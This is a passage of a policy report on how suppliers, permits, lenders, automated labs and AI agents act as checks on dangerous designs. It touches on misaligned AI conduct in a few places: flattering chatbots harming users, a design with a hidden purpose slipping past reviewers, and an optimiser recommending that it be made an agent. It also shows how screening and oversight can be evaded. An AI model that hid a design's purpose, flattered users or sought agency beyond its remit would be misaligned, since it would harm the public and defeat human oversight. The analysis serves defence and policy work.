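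Drug manufacturers learn a good deal about their customers and compounds from ordinary practice. A contract manufacturer usually wants toxicity data because its own staff will handle the compound, and a customer planning a clinical trial will have permissions to show. Under American quality rules, the two sides also agree in writing on who tests what. These arrangements are meant to ensure that the drug is pure and consistent, and they would expose a dishonest customer only if the customer's paperwork was inconsistent.

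Governments have recently paid more attention to who owns the manufacturer than to what it asks its customers. According to The Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026), American drug companies rely heavily on Chinese contract manufacturers, and the US government was due to publish a list of "biotechnology companies of concern" by 18 December 2026 under the BIOSECURE Act. The article also describes restrictions on procurement and investment. Such rules may push orders towards other manufacturers, but they don't require those manufacturers to ask what a molecule is for.

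Machine shops know even less about what they are making. In the early 2000s, the Malaysian company Scomi Precision Engineering made metal parts for a customer in Dubai. In October 2003, inspectors found them on a ship bound for Libya. The parts were for gas centrifuges, machines that can enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. The company said it had thought they were oil and gas equipment. A machinist who doesn't know what the rest of the machine is could easily make that mistake.

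A manufacturer's suspicion alone may not be enough to stop a dangerous order. In the late 1980s, British steel firms made enormous tubes that Iraq had ordered as petrochemical pipes. One firm had doubts, and its member of Parliament later said he had passed them on to the government in 1988. Shipments continued until April 1990, when customs officers seized the last tubes, sections of a gigantic gun barrel. The firm had no clear duty to refuse the order, and nobody with the power to stop it acted on the warning in time.

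### What makes a gatekeeper effective

Gatekeeping is easier when there are only a few suppliers. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, so one government department can write to all of them and check what they do. Where there are many suppliers, a customer turned away by one can try another.

By 2030, Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen orders and customers, and 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Suppose the industry only just meets both targets, and the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen. A dangerous order sent to a random supplier then has a 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, chance of being caught. If the buyer can try three suppliers and they don't share information about refused orders, the chance that at least one fills the order is 1 − 0.72³, or about 63%. If the first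 refusal leads the FBI to stop the buyer before he tries another supplier, the chance stays at 28%.

Reporting a refusal therefore adds more protection here than slightly better software would. If suppliers caught 95% of such orders rather than 90%, the persistent buyer would still succeed 56% of the time.

A buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen has an even better chance of getting an order through, so Monrad and colleagues also want rules and disclosures to leave buyers unsure which suppliers might let one through. The public list under NSTM-6 works against this, because honest buyers need to know which suppliers are on it and anyone can notice which are not. However, an unlisted supplier may still screen.

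A supplier that is hard to replace is of little use as a gatekeeper if it cannot recognise a hazard. The only mill that makes the footbridge's steel could stop the project, but the order gives it no reason to. DNA orders are unusual because they contain much of the information needed to judge them, at least when the sequence resembles something known. Monrad and colleagues warn that as AI agents become more capable, many current screening procedures may be inadequate unless they are changed further.

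Competition can undermine screening, which costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning customers away. Gammack points out that a supplier that skips screening may win the order, which is why companies like his are asking for regulation. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* also lists cost among the barriers, and presents shared screening software, the Common Mechanism, as a partial answer. The software makes screening cheaper but doesn't compensate a supplier for the sales it refuses. A rule that binds every competitor goes further toward solving that problem, because the customer can no longer take the same order to a supplier that doesn't screen.

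The last condition is that customers cannot make the product themselves. Nobody can build an advanced chip at home, but a small workshop can machine many metal parts from a drawing. DNA is becoming easier for customers to make themselves as benchtop machines improve. Gronvall also notes that DNA can be altered in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. She considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more money for vaccines and preparing hospitals for pandemics.

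Monrad and colleagues have started a programme on other points in the supply chain, including contract research firms and automated laboratories, in case DNA suppliers become less effective gatekeepers. They are prepared to give screening a lower priority if it stops working as well as they had hoped.

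## Permits, financing and procurement as delay and as inspection

A DNA synthesis company can stop a design by refusing one order. Permit offices, banks and purchasing departments refuse less often, but they can take years to approve a design. Implementation friction is the time, money and effort that permits, financing and procurement add between a design and its use. It delays the design's use and may also lead someone to inspect the design. Most published figures measure only the delay, so they are of little use for estimating how many bad designs anyone notices.

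### Waiting and looking

Suppose that people who examine a flawed design discover problems at an average rate of 0.5 a year. If that rate is constant, the chance that they find one within T years is

P = 1 − e^(−0.5T)

where e is about 2.718. A four-year process gives 86%, and a six-month process gives 22%.

T counts only the time someone spends examining the design. If the footbridge's application sits unread for three and a half of its four years, the chance is still 22%. Sound designs wait as long as flawed ones, and the last column of the table shows this delay for a batch of 100 designs, ten of them flawed.

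| Process | Chance of finding a flaw | Years of delay to sound designs for each flaw found |
|---|---|---|
| Four years, with reviewers looking throughout | 86% | 42 |
| Four years, with reviewers looking for six months | 22% | 163 |
| Six months, with reviewers looking throughout | 22% | 20 |
| Six months, with reviewers who find problems four times as fast | 63% | 7 |

The rate of 0.5 is invented, and real flaws vary in how easy they are to find. If 30% of them lie in a shared blind spot, four years of review finds 61%, and no amount of extra time finds more than 70%. Time when nobody is reviewing the design can still help if outsiders are learning, since a similar bridge might sway in another town. If such news exposes a flaw at a rate of 0.05 a year, the four-year process with six months of review finds 35% of flaws rather than 22%.

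### Environmental reviews and grid queues

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to consider a project's possible impacts and hear from the public before approving it (WHYY, *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews*). Agencies must also compare alternatives, including not building at all, according to the road builders' association ARTBA (2024). If the footbridge needed such a review, officials would ask about fish, floodwater and noise, and perhaps whether a bus service could replace it, but they would have no reason to redo the calculations for its joints.

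Projects likely to have significant effects need an environmental impact statement. The median time for statements finished in 2024 was 2.2 years, down from 3.6 years in 2019, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). The Council, a White House office, counted 1,903 statements over 15 years, of which 118 were finished within a year and 15 took between 13 and 14 years. About 99% of reviews take a lighter form. For transport projects, the environmental assessments that agencies began and finished between 2021 and 2023 took an average of 9.6 months. Some impact statements take five years or more, but that is far from typical of reviews, contrary to WHYY's report that they often take that long.

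The Council's measure includes time when work was paused, whether the agency, the applicant or Congress caused the pause, and agencies have not consistently recorded these pauses. The figures therefore don't show how much of the 2.2 years was spent examining projects.

There is some evidence that longer preparation is useful. R Street Institute (2021), a think tank, reports that it correlates with victories in court, and that the Forest Service, which works quickly, was 1.4 times as likely as other agencies to be sued. Slower agencies may study environmental effects more carefully, or they may only prepare more documentation for court.

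New power plants also have to apply for a connection to the grid. The median time in the queue rose from 20 months in 2005 to 60 months in 2025, according to Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) gives a median of 4.8 years for projects that began operating in the first half of 2026.

Grid engineers calculate whether the lines and transformers can carry a new plant's power, what happens if the plant suddenly disconnects, and who should pay for upgrades. Much of the wait comes from projects ahead of it in the queue, which may never be built. Projects totalling 245 gigawatts left the queues in one six-month period. When one leaves, engineers may have to repeat their calculations for the projects behind it. They learn a good deal about the grid this way, but little about the design of a solar farm.

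### What lenders and insurers look for

A bank that finances a toll bridge or a power station often depends on the project's income for repayment, so it has a reason to look for flaws that would stop that income. It usually appoints an independent engineer, who reports to the bank although the borrower pays the fee. The engineer checks whether the technology has worked elsewhere at the same size, whether the contractor's price and timetable are realistic, and whether the forecasts allow for breakdowns. During construction, the engineer visits the site and confirms progress before the bank releases each instalment. Louis Berger, by contrast, reviewed the Florida footbridge for a fee negotiated with the designer.

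Insurers look for ways a project could lead to a claim. Hartford Steam Boiler, an American company founded in 1866, sold insurance with regular boiler inspections because preventing an explosion was cheaper than paying for one. Insurers of heavy lifts at sea commonly require a surveyor to approve the lifting plan and the weather before work begins. French builders must carry ten-year insurance against serious structural defects, and insurers often want an independent inspector involved before they offer it.

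These inspectors are well placed to catch an honest error in a large structure, but they concentrate on losses that would reach the lender or insurer. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (August 2026) advised lenders to data-centre projects to focus on approval delays, cost overruns, payments tied to milestones, and their right to take over project contracts, a focus that protects the loan. A bank whose loan ends after 20 years has little reason to worry about a flaw that appears after 30, and a company that pays from its own cash doesn't need a lender's engineer.

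Financial requirements can also hinder projects without any inspection. Most large electricity users in Texas had to put up $50,000 of security per megawatt to enter a grid planning study, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For a 500-megawatt data centre, that is $25 million. The requirement discourages speculative applications, but a well-funded developer can meet it without anyone reading the design.

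### Tenders, suppliers and acceptance tests

Once the town has its money, it invites companies to bid for the work. European Union rules generally give bidders at least 30 days to respond to an open tender for a large public contract. At a discovery rate of 0.5 a year, a month of looking has only a 4% chance of exposing a flaw. Bidders may be more likely to find one, because they have to price every weld and could lose money if the drawings are wrong. But they don't always report what they find, because a contractor who notices a missing beam can bid low, win the job and charge a high price for the beam later.

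The purchasing manager also checks whether each supplier is qualified. She might ask for its accounts, certificates and references, then visit the workshop and inspect a sample part. A supplier that passes these checks will probably make what the drawing shows, including any mistakes in it.

Acceptance tests come last. Engineers usually test a machine such as the damper at the factory and again after installation, and the buyer can withhold payment if it fails. These tests only check the machine against its specification, so a test under realistic conditions reveals more. After engineers added dampers to London's Millennium Bridge, they had 2,000 people walk across it in January 2002 before it reopened. A similar test in the spring of 2000, before the bridge first opened, would probably have revealed the sway and taken a day at most.

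### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions will limit how fast AI changes the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish four stages: inventing AI methods, turning them into products, adopting the products, and reorganising society around them. Progress in methods can be sudden, but people and organisations slow the later stages, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic effects to take decades.

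"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main historical example. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. As an early sign of the same gap with AI, the paper cites figures from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

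Narayanan and Kapoor also think this slowness improves safety, because organisations try a system on less important tasks before they trust it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, an organisation would shut it down long before putting it in charge of a factory. Financial controls and safety regulations add further protection.

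This depends heavily on who is looking, as one of their own examples shows. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little use for an early warning. The developers had time to find the problem during internal testing, but it came to light only when hospitals were using the tool.

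"AI as Normal Technology" gives only limited support to a design-only arrangement. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people can usefully approve every AI decision, because reviewers tend to start approving without checking, or organizations that do check lose to less careful competitors. A town that sends thousands of AI designs to the same permit officer should expect this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

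Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which developers create superintelligent AI in relative isolation inside a laboratory. Most of the institutions Narayanan and Kapoor rely on would then see little of the system until late. Someone would still have to build and power the data centres, but a permit officer reviewing their water use would learn nothing about what the AI can do.

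Misuse is a more immediate difficulty. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They say their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers and on society's ability to withstand attacks, and never depended on slow adoption. For biological weapons, they point to the difficulty of obtaining materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and recommend better screening of DNA orders. On this account, the gatekeepers discussed earlier matter more for stopping an attacker than the average length of a permit review does.

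Some effects appear only when many people use a product. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users surprised most observers. Keeping such a chatbot off the market for four years would have postponed that harm but might not have revealed it.

### How Washington shortened its reviews

Governments can also speed up permitting. In February 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality moved to withdraw the regulations that had told agencies how to apply NEPA. In April, the Interior Department introduced emergency procedures for energy and mining projects that allow about 14 days for an environmental assessment and 28 for an impact statement. It approved a uranium mine in Utah after 11 days. If reviewers discover flaws at a rate of 0.5 a year, they find about 4% of them in 28 days. To find as many in that time as they would in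 six months, they would have to work more than six times as fast.

In May 2025, the Supreme Court narrowed what reviewers must consider, ruling that an agency assessing a proposed crude oil railway in Utah did not have to study the effects of separate projects such as oil wells and refineries. A law passed that July lets developers pay a fee to set a deadline of six months for an assessment or one year for an impact statement.

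The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a permitting reform bill, by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026). The House then approved it by 249 to 176 and sent it to President Trump, who supported it. CBS News' *Senate passes bipartisan permitting reform bill designed to boost energy projects* reports that supporters blamed slow permits for high costs, while opponents feared the bill would weaken protection for air and water and make data centres easier to approve.

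Some of the bill removes waiting without removing any looking. It requires agencies to carry out reviews at the same time where possible. Two six-month reviews then take six months instead of a year, and the reviewers spend just as long on the project. (Software that drafts or reviews applications could save waiting time too, if people still check the substance.)

Other parts of the bill reduce scrutiny. Mint's *What's in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump's Desk* explains that the bill excludes projects with limited federal involvement and some upgrades to existing gas pipelines from NEPA review. It also cuts the time for filing a NEPA lawsuit from six years to 150 days. Most opponents of a large project probably know about it early, so the shorter deadline may matter less than another change Mint describes, which bars courts from halting projects or cancelling permits. A local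 group might file in time, prove that the agency overlooked something, and still be unable to stop construction.

It is uncertain how much faster projects will be built. A 2023 law had already given agencies two years to complete impact statements, a deadline they could extend. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, argues that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay.

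### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the state's grid until they had audited the projects. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and that about 90% of the requests were for data centres. POWER Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) adds that some data centres had failed to answer an earlier survey about their power and water use, and that Abbott threatened to deny connections to projects that did not comply.

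The research firm BloombergNEF has warned that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion, Patel (2026) reports in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*.

This pause did lead to scrutiny of the projects. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, asked developers more than 250 questions, and 95% of projects had responded by early December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Abbott's order covered financing, power, water, effects on neighbours and ownership, but not what the AI systems inside the data centres would do. The public may see little of the detail, since developers of only six of more than 400 projects had indicated that they might let ERCOT publish their individual answers.

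The pause also had gaps. National Law Review noted that it might not cover about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or sites that generate their own power and stay off the grid. In September, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop approving permits for data centres as well, but campaigners noticed in October that some construction permits were still going through. The regulator suspended those permits and replaced its automated filing system, which could clear permits without staff review, with paper applications that staff would review, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

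The regulator resumed its reviews in November, after Abbott's office said ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts. ERCOT had not yet published its findings, and the campaign group Public Citizen complained that the regulator had not explained how they would affect its decisions. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that at least one project, a $24 billion SpaceX data centre, had already received a permit. If the officials who decided on that permit didn't have ERCOT's findings, the pause delayed the project without improving the review.

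Still, one letter from Abbott held up hundreds of projects within days. He could do this because data centres are large, stay in one place and usually need the grid. He could not have done the same to a program that people download at home. The power also depends on who holds office. Abbott lost his bid for re-election in November, and his successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium of her own.

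### Which designs wait longest

Permits, financing and procurement delay large structures most, particularly those that occupy land, need a grid connection or federal approval, and rely on borrowed money. These processes protect reasonably well against unintentional design errors, because they weigh most on structures whose flaws can kill people, such as bridges and power stations, and because several of the inspectors have a financial reason to find the flaws.

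The most dangerous designs don't reliably face the longest waits. The Center for Growth and Opportunity found that solar and wind projects have the longest environmental impact statements, while nuclear and hydroelectric projects tend to have the shortest. This suggests that the length of an environmental review depends on something other than how much harm an accident could do. Nuclear plants also need a separate safety licence, so a shorter environmental review doesn't mean that they escape scrutiny.

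A malicious operator has good reason to choose something small, portable and cheap enough to buy without a loan. Toxic chemicals and harmful software can fit that description. When a project does need a permit, a long review helps only if somebody checks the operator's answers.

A design with a hidden purpose could pass through permits, financing and procurement as part of a larger project. The footbridge might spend four years with environmental officials, a bank's engineer and competing bidders, none of whom has to read the damper's control software. A month after the opening, the supplier might send a new version of that software, which the town could install the same evening without a permit, a loan or a tender. The crowd test would have covered only the old version, so the town could require an independent check of the new code and another crowd test before installing it.

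## Laboratories and factories that run without people

A new version of the damper's software can take effect without anyone touching the bridge. Some laboratories and factories now do physical work similarly. A customer or a program sends a file, and machines, rather than a technician, mix the chemicals or cut the metal. People still pay for the work, set its limits and supply the materials.

Laboratories and factories that run without people take three main forms. In a cloud laboratory, robots run instructions that a customer sends from elsewhere. In a self-driving laboratory, software also reads the results and chooses the next experiment. A lights-out factory makes goods with no staff on the production floor, so its owner could switch off the lights. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta note in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (2025) that some people use the first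 two terms interchangeably. The difference matters for a design-only system because a cloud laboratory's customer chooses every experiment, while a self-driving laboratory's owner may choose only the aim.

All three still depend on people for several tasks.

| Task | Cloud laboratory | Self-driving laboratory | Lights-out factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Staff load samples and chemicals | Staff also buy new materials that the software suggests | Staff bring materials and take goods away |
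| Maintenance | Technicians repair and recalibrate the robots | Technicians also trace faults that spoil the data | Technicians replace worn tools and clear jams |
| Safety approval | The provider decides which procedures and materials to accept | Scientists limit what the software may choose | Engineers approve the machines, guards and emergency stops |
| Release | The customer interprets the data | Scientists confirm the best results | Quality staff approve the goods |

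### Ordering an experiment from a distance

A new customer of a cloud laboratory typically gives a name, an employer or university, and payment details, according to Brockmann and colleagues. The customer then specifies the experiment in the provider's software and either posts samples or uses the provider's stock. Data often arrive while the robots are still working, so the customer can change the instructions partway through. The provider then sends a report and sometimes returns the material. The Guardian reported in 2022 that at Strateos, an American provider, magnetic conveyors carried samples between workstations, where robot arms loaded them into instruments.

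Few such services exist. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a forum post from early 2026, names three main commercial providers: Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo Bioworks. RAND counted 15 cloud laboratory organisations in 2025, but the post suggests that most of them serve only their owners. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Each provider has its own software for describing experiments, and its staff help customers translate their procedures.

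The machines also limit what customers can order. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that cloud laboratories are best suited to experiments that combine an established set of operations. An unusual procedure may need an instrument that the robots cannot reach or a step that nobody has automated.

### A-Lab and its 41 compounds

A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, became famous in November 2023, when Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. They had chosen the targets using predictions from Google DeepMind and the Materials Project, a public database.

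For each target, software trained on published research proposed starting powders and a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and ground the product. An instrument measured how the product scattered X-rays, and other software used the pattern to estimate what it contained. If less than half of it was the target, the laboratory tried another recipe. Of the 41 reported successes, 35 came from recipes based on published research and six from the laboratory's own trial and error.

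Chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined A-Lab's results in a 2024 *PRX Energy* paper and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They estimated that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in a disordered form. The predictions had placed different metals at separate, regular positions in the crystal, but in the likely products the metals shared positions at random. The two forms can have very similar X-ray patterns, and they found that the automated analysis could not yet reliably tell them apart.

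Ceder conceded that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. A-Lab did show that robots could prepare and test powders for days with little help, but it was weak at identifying what they had made. An experienced chemist might have doubted the results before publication, although chemists did publish them.

### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots

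In the protein project described earlier, GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston. Each design specified the contents of a plate with 384 small wells, which held four copies each of 78 mixtures, plus controls, as Smith, Wong and colleagues explain in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 wrote each design as a data file. A validation program rejected files that called for unavailable ingredients or volumes outside the permitted range, and other software turned the rest into instructions for the robots.

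Over six months and six rounds, the laboratory tested 480 of GPT-5's plates, with 29,527 different mixtures. The whole project covered about 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. In the first three rounds, another language model's criticism helped determine which valid designs to run. The team chose at random in the next two rounds and used a scoring guide written by experts in the last. Scientists apparently did not approve each plate individually.

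During the first three rounds, GPT-5 had no internet access and produced only designs and notes, much as a design-only system would. Its designs still had physical effects, because software passed them to robots. So whether a system is design-only in practice depends on both what it can do and what its developers connect to its output.

People did much more than choose the goal. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' procedures, made the cell extract that produces the protein, and loaded and unloaded materials. In response to criticism in GPT-5's notes of variation of more than 40% between copies of the same mixture, staff tested the stock solutions by hand and changed several of them. Typical variation then fell to 17%. Staff also bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the practical details still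 need experienced operators.

The headline 40% reduction in cost comes from tests in small tubes, which the team says it ran by hand. In these tubes, the winning mixture produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre, compared with 0.29 in the robots' plates, probably because the tubes let in more oxygen. The team compared its result with a record published by another group, so differences in materials and handling may explain part of the improvement. When the team tried one of its best mixtures on 12 other proteins, a standard test detected only six of them.

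Larger installations are planned. In December 2025, the US Department of Energy presented a Ginkgo-built system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory as the prototype for a much bigger facility for studying microbes. The same month, Google DeepMind announced that it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026. More robots don't necessarily mean more experiments, though. *Heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go* says that visitors to biology laboratories are sure to see idle robots.

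### How far lights-out production extends

The Japanese company FANUC has used robots to build other robots near Mount Fuji for years, and parts of its operation reportedly run for up to 30 days without supervision. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, says a factory it opened in Beijing in 2024 can make 10 million phones a year. Staff there still maintain the equipment. Many machine shops run unattended only overnight, with a worker loading metal in the evening and collecting finished parts in the morning.

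Factories that run without people are unusual. The International Federation of Robotics counted an average of 162 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide in 2023. South Korea had the most, with 1,012, or about ten employees for each robot. A few factories could still be running without workers, but these averages suggest that most production is not fully automated. Some companies have also automated too much and later cut back. In 2018, after Tesla had trouble producing its Model 3 car, Elon Musk called the company's excessive automation a mistake.

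A factory with no workers on the floor may still need people to make decisions about its product. In the European Union, a manufacturer may not release a batch of medicine until a "qualified person" has certified it, even if robots did all the work.

An automated line also can't accept just any design. Engineers build a phone line around one family of phones and have to change its tools, programs and tests to make another product. Chip foundries come closer to an automated factory that accepts any design, since automated vehicles carry silicon wafers between machines and the same plant makes chips for many customers. But every layout has to follow the foundry's manufacturing rules. Online machining services such as Protolabs can check an uploaded drawing and quote a price automatically, within limits on size, shape and material.

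No factory of this kind could build the footbridge on a riverbank from its drawings. Such factories could more realistically make the damper, with one automated supplier machining its housing and another making its circuit board, and neither having information about the other's part. The town's technician would then be the first person to handle the assembled device.

### What a technician might have noticed

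Ginkgo's validation program missed two flawed plates, which the team discovered only after the robots had run them. On one, GPT-5 had changed the required amount of a basic ingredient to make room for others, and the wells received too much liquid. On the other, a unit conversion mistake left every well with only two sugars, so none could produce protein. A technician filling that plate by hand might well have stopped to ask why the other ingredients were missing.

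Two bad plates out of 480 is a good record, and the loss was small. The same delay would be more serious if a mixture could explode. Brockmann and colleagues observe that cloud laboratories cannot replace in-person monitoring, which allows more frequent quality checks and earlier detection of mistakes. People working beside an experiment can also notice a smell or an odd colour that nobody thought to measure.

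Software can replace some of this informal noticing. In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), a program caught volume and geometry errors in simulation before a run began. It also designed experiments to trace subtler physical faults, such as a liquid settling into layers or residue clinging to a pipette tip. This works best for problems that show up in the data. A person in the room can still more easily notice harm that no measurement records.

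A technician can also refuse a job, or delay it while she asks someone else, whereas a robot stops only when a rule or sensor triggers a stop. But some technicians provide little protection. The machinists who made centrifuge parts for Libya handled each piece, but had little reason to object because the parts looked ordinary. Automation removes the most protection where the person it replaces understands enough of the work to recognise a problem.

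Customers may no longer have to explain their experiments either. According to an account of early cloud laboratories in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019), the operator of a cloud laboratory does not necessarily know what the experiment is, whereas customers of a contract research organisation have to tell it what experiment its staff should carry out. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, however, expects that a customer who wanted to make a pathogen would face awkward questions about the protocol and its purpose.

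Both accounts could be right. Today's providers ask questions partly because their staff have to help set up the experiment. If software makes that help unnecessary, providers will stop asking unless they continue for security reasons.

### What software can enforce

Automation also has advantages for oversight. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that a cloud laboratory automatically links each result to the commands that produced it. A technician who adds slightly too much acid might not write it down. After an accident, investigators could use the log to establish what the machines did and, unless the account had been shared or stolen, who ordered it. They would still have to ask the customer the reason for the order.

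Automated screening can also be more consistent. Suppose each technician has a 10% chance of recognising a dangerous procedure, and a different technician handles each of ten runs. The chance that at least one of them notices is about 65%. Software whose rules cover 80% of dangerous procedures would catch that 80% on the first run, before any harm, but would miss the other 20% on every run. If technicians also have a 10% chance of recognising the procedures the software misses, using both would catch about 93% within ten runs. These figures are invented, but the example gives a reason to keep some people involved even when the software is better than any one of them.

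Machines can also enforce limits that a busy person might forget. Ginkgo's program allowed GPT-5 to use only listed ingredients, in set volumes, and the team did not let it write the robots' procedures. After the overfilled plate, the team added a check for that mistake, which then applied to every later design.

These limits work only for hazards that somebody has described. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that controls based on a model of the equipment cannot cover dangers missing from that model, and that a monitor that misses a hazard does not make the equipment safe. It also separates equipment safety from biosecurity. A barrier that keeps a robot arm away from people does not protect against a harmful organism growing in a dish, and neither a barrier nor an ingredient list stops harmful information from leaving the laboratory.

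Automated checks are therefore good at catching honest design errors that call for impossible volumes, but worse at catching a plausible recipe that happens to be useless. They could also hinder a design with a hidden purpose if that purpose requires something outside the checks' limits. The restriction that matters most to a malicious operator may be the one on who can place orders.

### Screening customers and experiments

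A customer of a remote laboratory can design an experiment in one country and have robots run it in another. In July 2026, *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* concluded that biosecurity policy did not address the dangers of combining such laboratories with capable AI models. The paper cites a proposal for cloud laboratories to verify who their customers are and form a security consortium, modelled on the one created by companies that make DNA.

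Some laws already apply. Brockmann and colleagues explain that a customer may need an export licence to send a listed pathogen or toxin to a laboratory abroad, and the laboratory may need one to send it back. Experimental data can also count as controlled technology, but much of what a cloud laboratory produces would probably be exempt as basic research. Export rules leave a gap when the customer and the laboratory are in the same country.

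Screening DNA orders covers only part of the problem, because a customer can mail in a biological sample that no DNA maker has recently seen. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* therefore recommends checking the protocol as well as the DNA. Gault, an independent researcher who built a prototype screening tool at a hackathon in 2026, argues for judging the whole workflow rather than isolated steps. A step that grows cells looks routine by itself, but a reviewer may judge it differently after reading which organism the customer supplied and what the next steps are.

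Other proposals differ on how much to leave to software. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* would have a program detect procedures that make DNA or RNA and send them for sequence screening. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) would refer complex protocols in sensitive areas to human committees. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) combines several controls, including approval of experiments, monitoring of users' behaviour, biosafety oversight and audits. A laboratory could use all of these, with software separating out the routine jobs so that a committee has time to read the others.

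Adoption has been patchy. According to *Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper on safety limits for self-driving laboratories, Emerald authenticates users and checks their commands against definitions of authorised experiments. This should block commands outside an approved experiment, but it protects against misuse only if whoever approved the experiment considered misuse. Brockmann and colleagues warned in 2025 that limited screening might not deter a determined customer who could hide their identity and intentions. Monrad and colleagues, whose work on automated laboratories is only starting, want better ways to pass signs of misuse to law enforcement.

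A refused customer may have other options. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* notes that securing cloud laboratories may not be enough if people can send the work to unregulated machines. Robots that move liquids now cost as little as $16,000, according to *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, although using one still takes biological skill. For small numbers of unusual experiments, the post's author worries more about contract research organisations, where people do the work by hand.

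## Competition and the transfer of implementation to AI agents

Robots can replace the technicians who fill lab plates or cut parts. AI agents could replace many of the remaining implementers, including the people who choose suppliers, file applications or approve payments. The owner of a design-only system can connect its output to such an agent at any time, and has a reason to do so once competitors have done the same.

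### Why agents might displace advisers

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, since revised), the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that AI systems that act will displace those that only advise. The essay responds to Karnofsky's proposal for tools that display their recommendations and leave people to act on them. Gwern expects agents to beat such tools on both economic value and intelligence.

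Customers want results more than advice, which gives companies an economic reason to let AI agents carry out plans. A driver, for example, would rather arrive without driving than get good directions. People also slow a process down. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of those decisions. The better the program gets, the more its owner gains by replacing the overseer, perhaps even with an AI that is worse in other respects.

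Human help can also become a handicap. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. Gwern writes that from around 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

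One argument that agents will be more intelligent than tools is that a system learns more if it can choose what to try. A collection of random robot-arm movements would contain almost no successful grips, so a system that only studied it would learn little about gripping. A system that tries a movement, observes the result and adjusts can make progress. An agent can also act as a tool by only giving answers, so with enough data to learn when acting helps, it should perform at least as well as a tool.

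This second argument has less force against a design-only system than against Karnofsky's tool. Many of Gwern's examples of useful "actions" happen inside a computer, such as choosing which data to train on or how long to work on a problem. The footbridge optimiser could make these choices without ordering any steel. People can also run experiments for a system and return the results, as the scientists at Red Queen Bio did for GPT-5, but they would be slower than an agent with its own laboratory.

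*Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, describes another route. The best plan makes good use of everything its owner has, including the AI. If the town asks for the cheapest way to build its bridge, the optimiser may therefore recommend that the town let it negotiate with suppliers. By following this good advice, the town would turn the optimiser into an agent.

### What faster design does to the rest of the project

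Amdahl's law, the rule behind the trading example, gives the benefit of speeding up one part of a process. If that part takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

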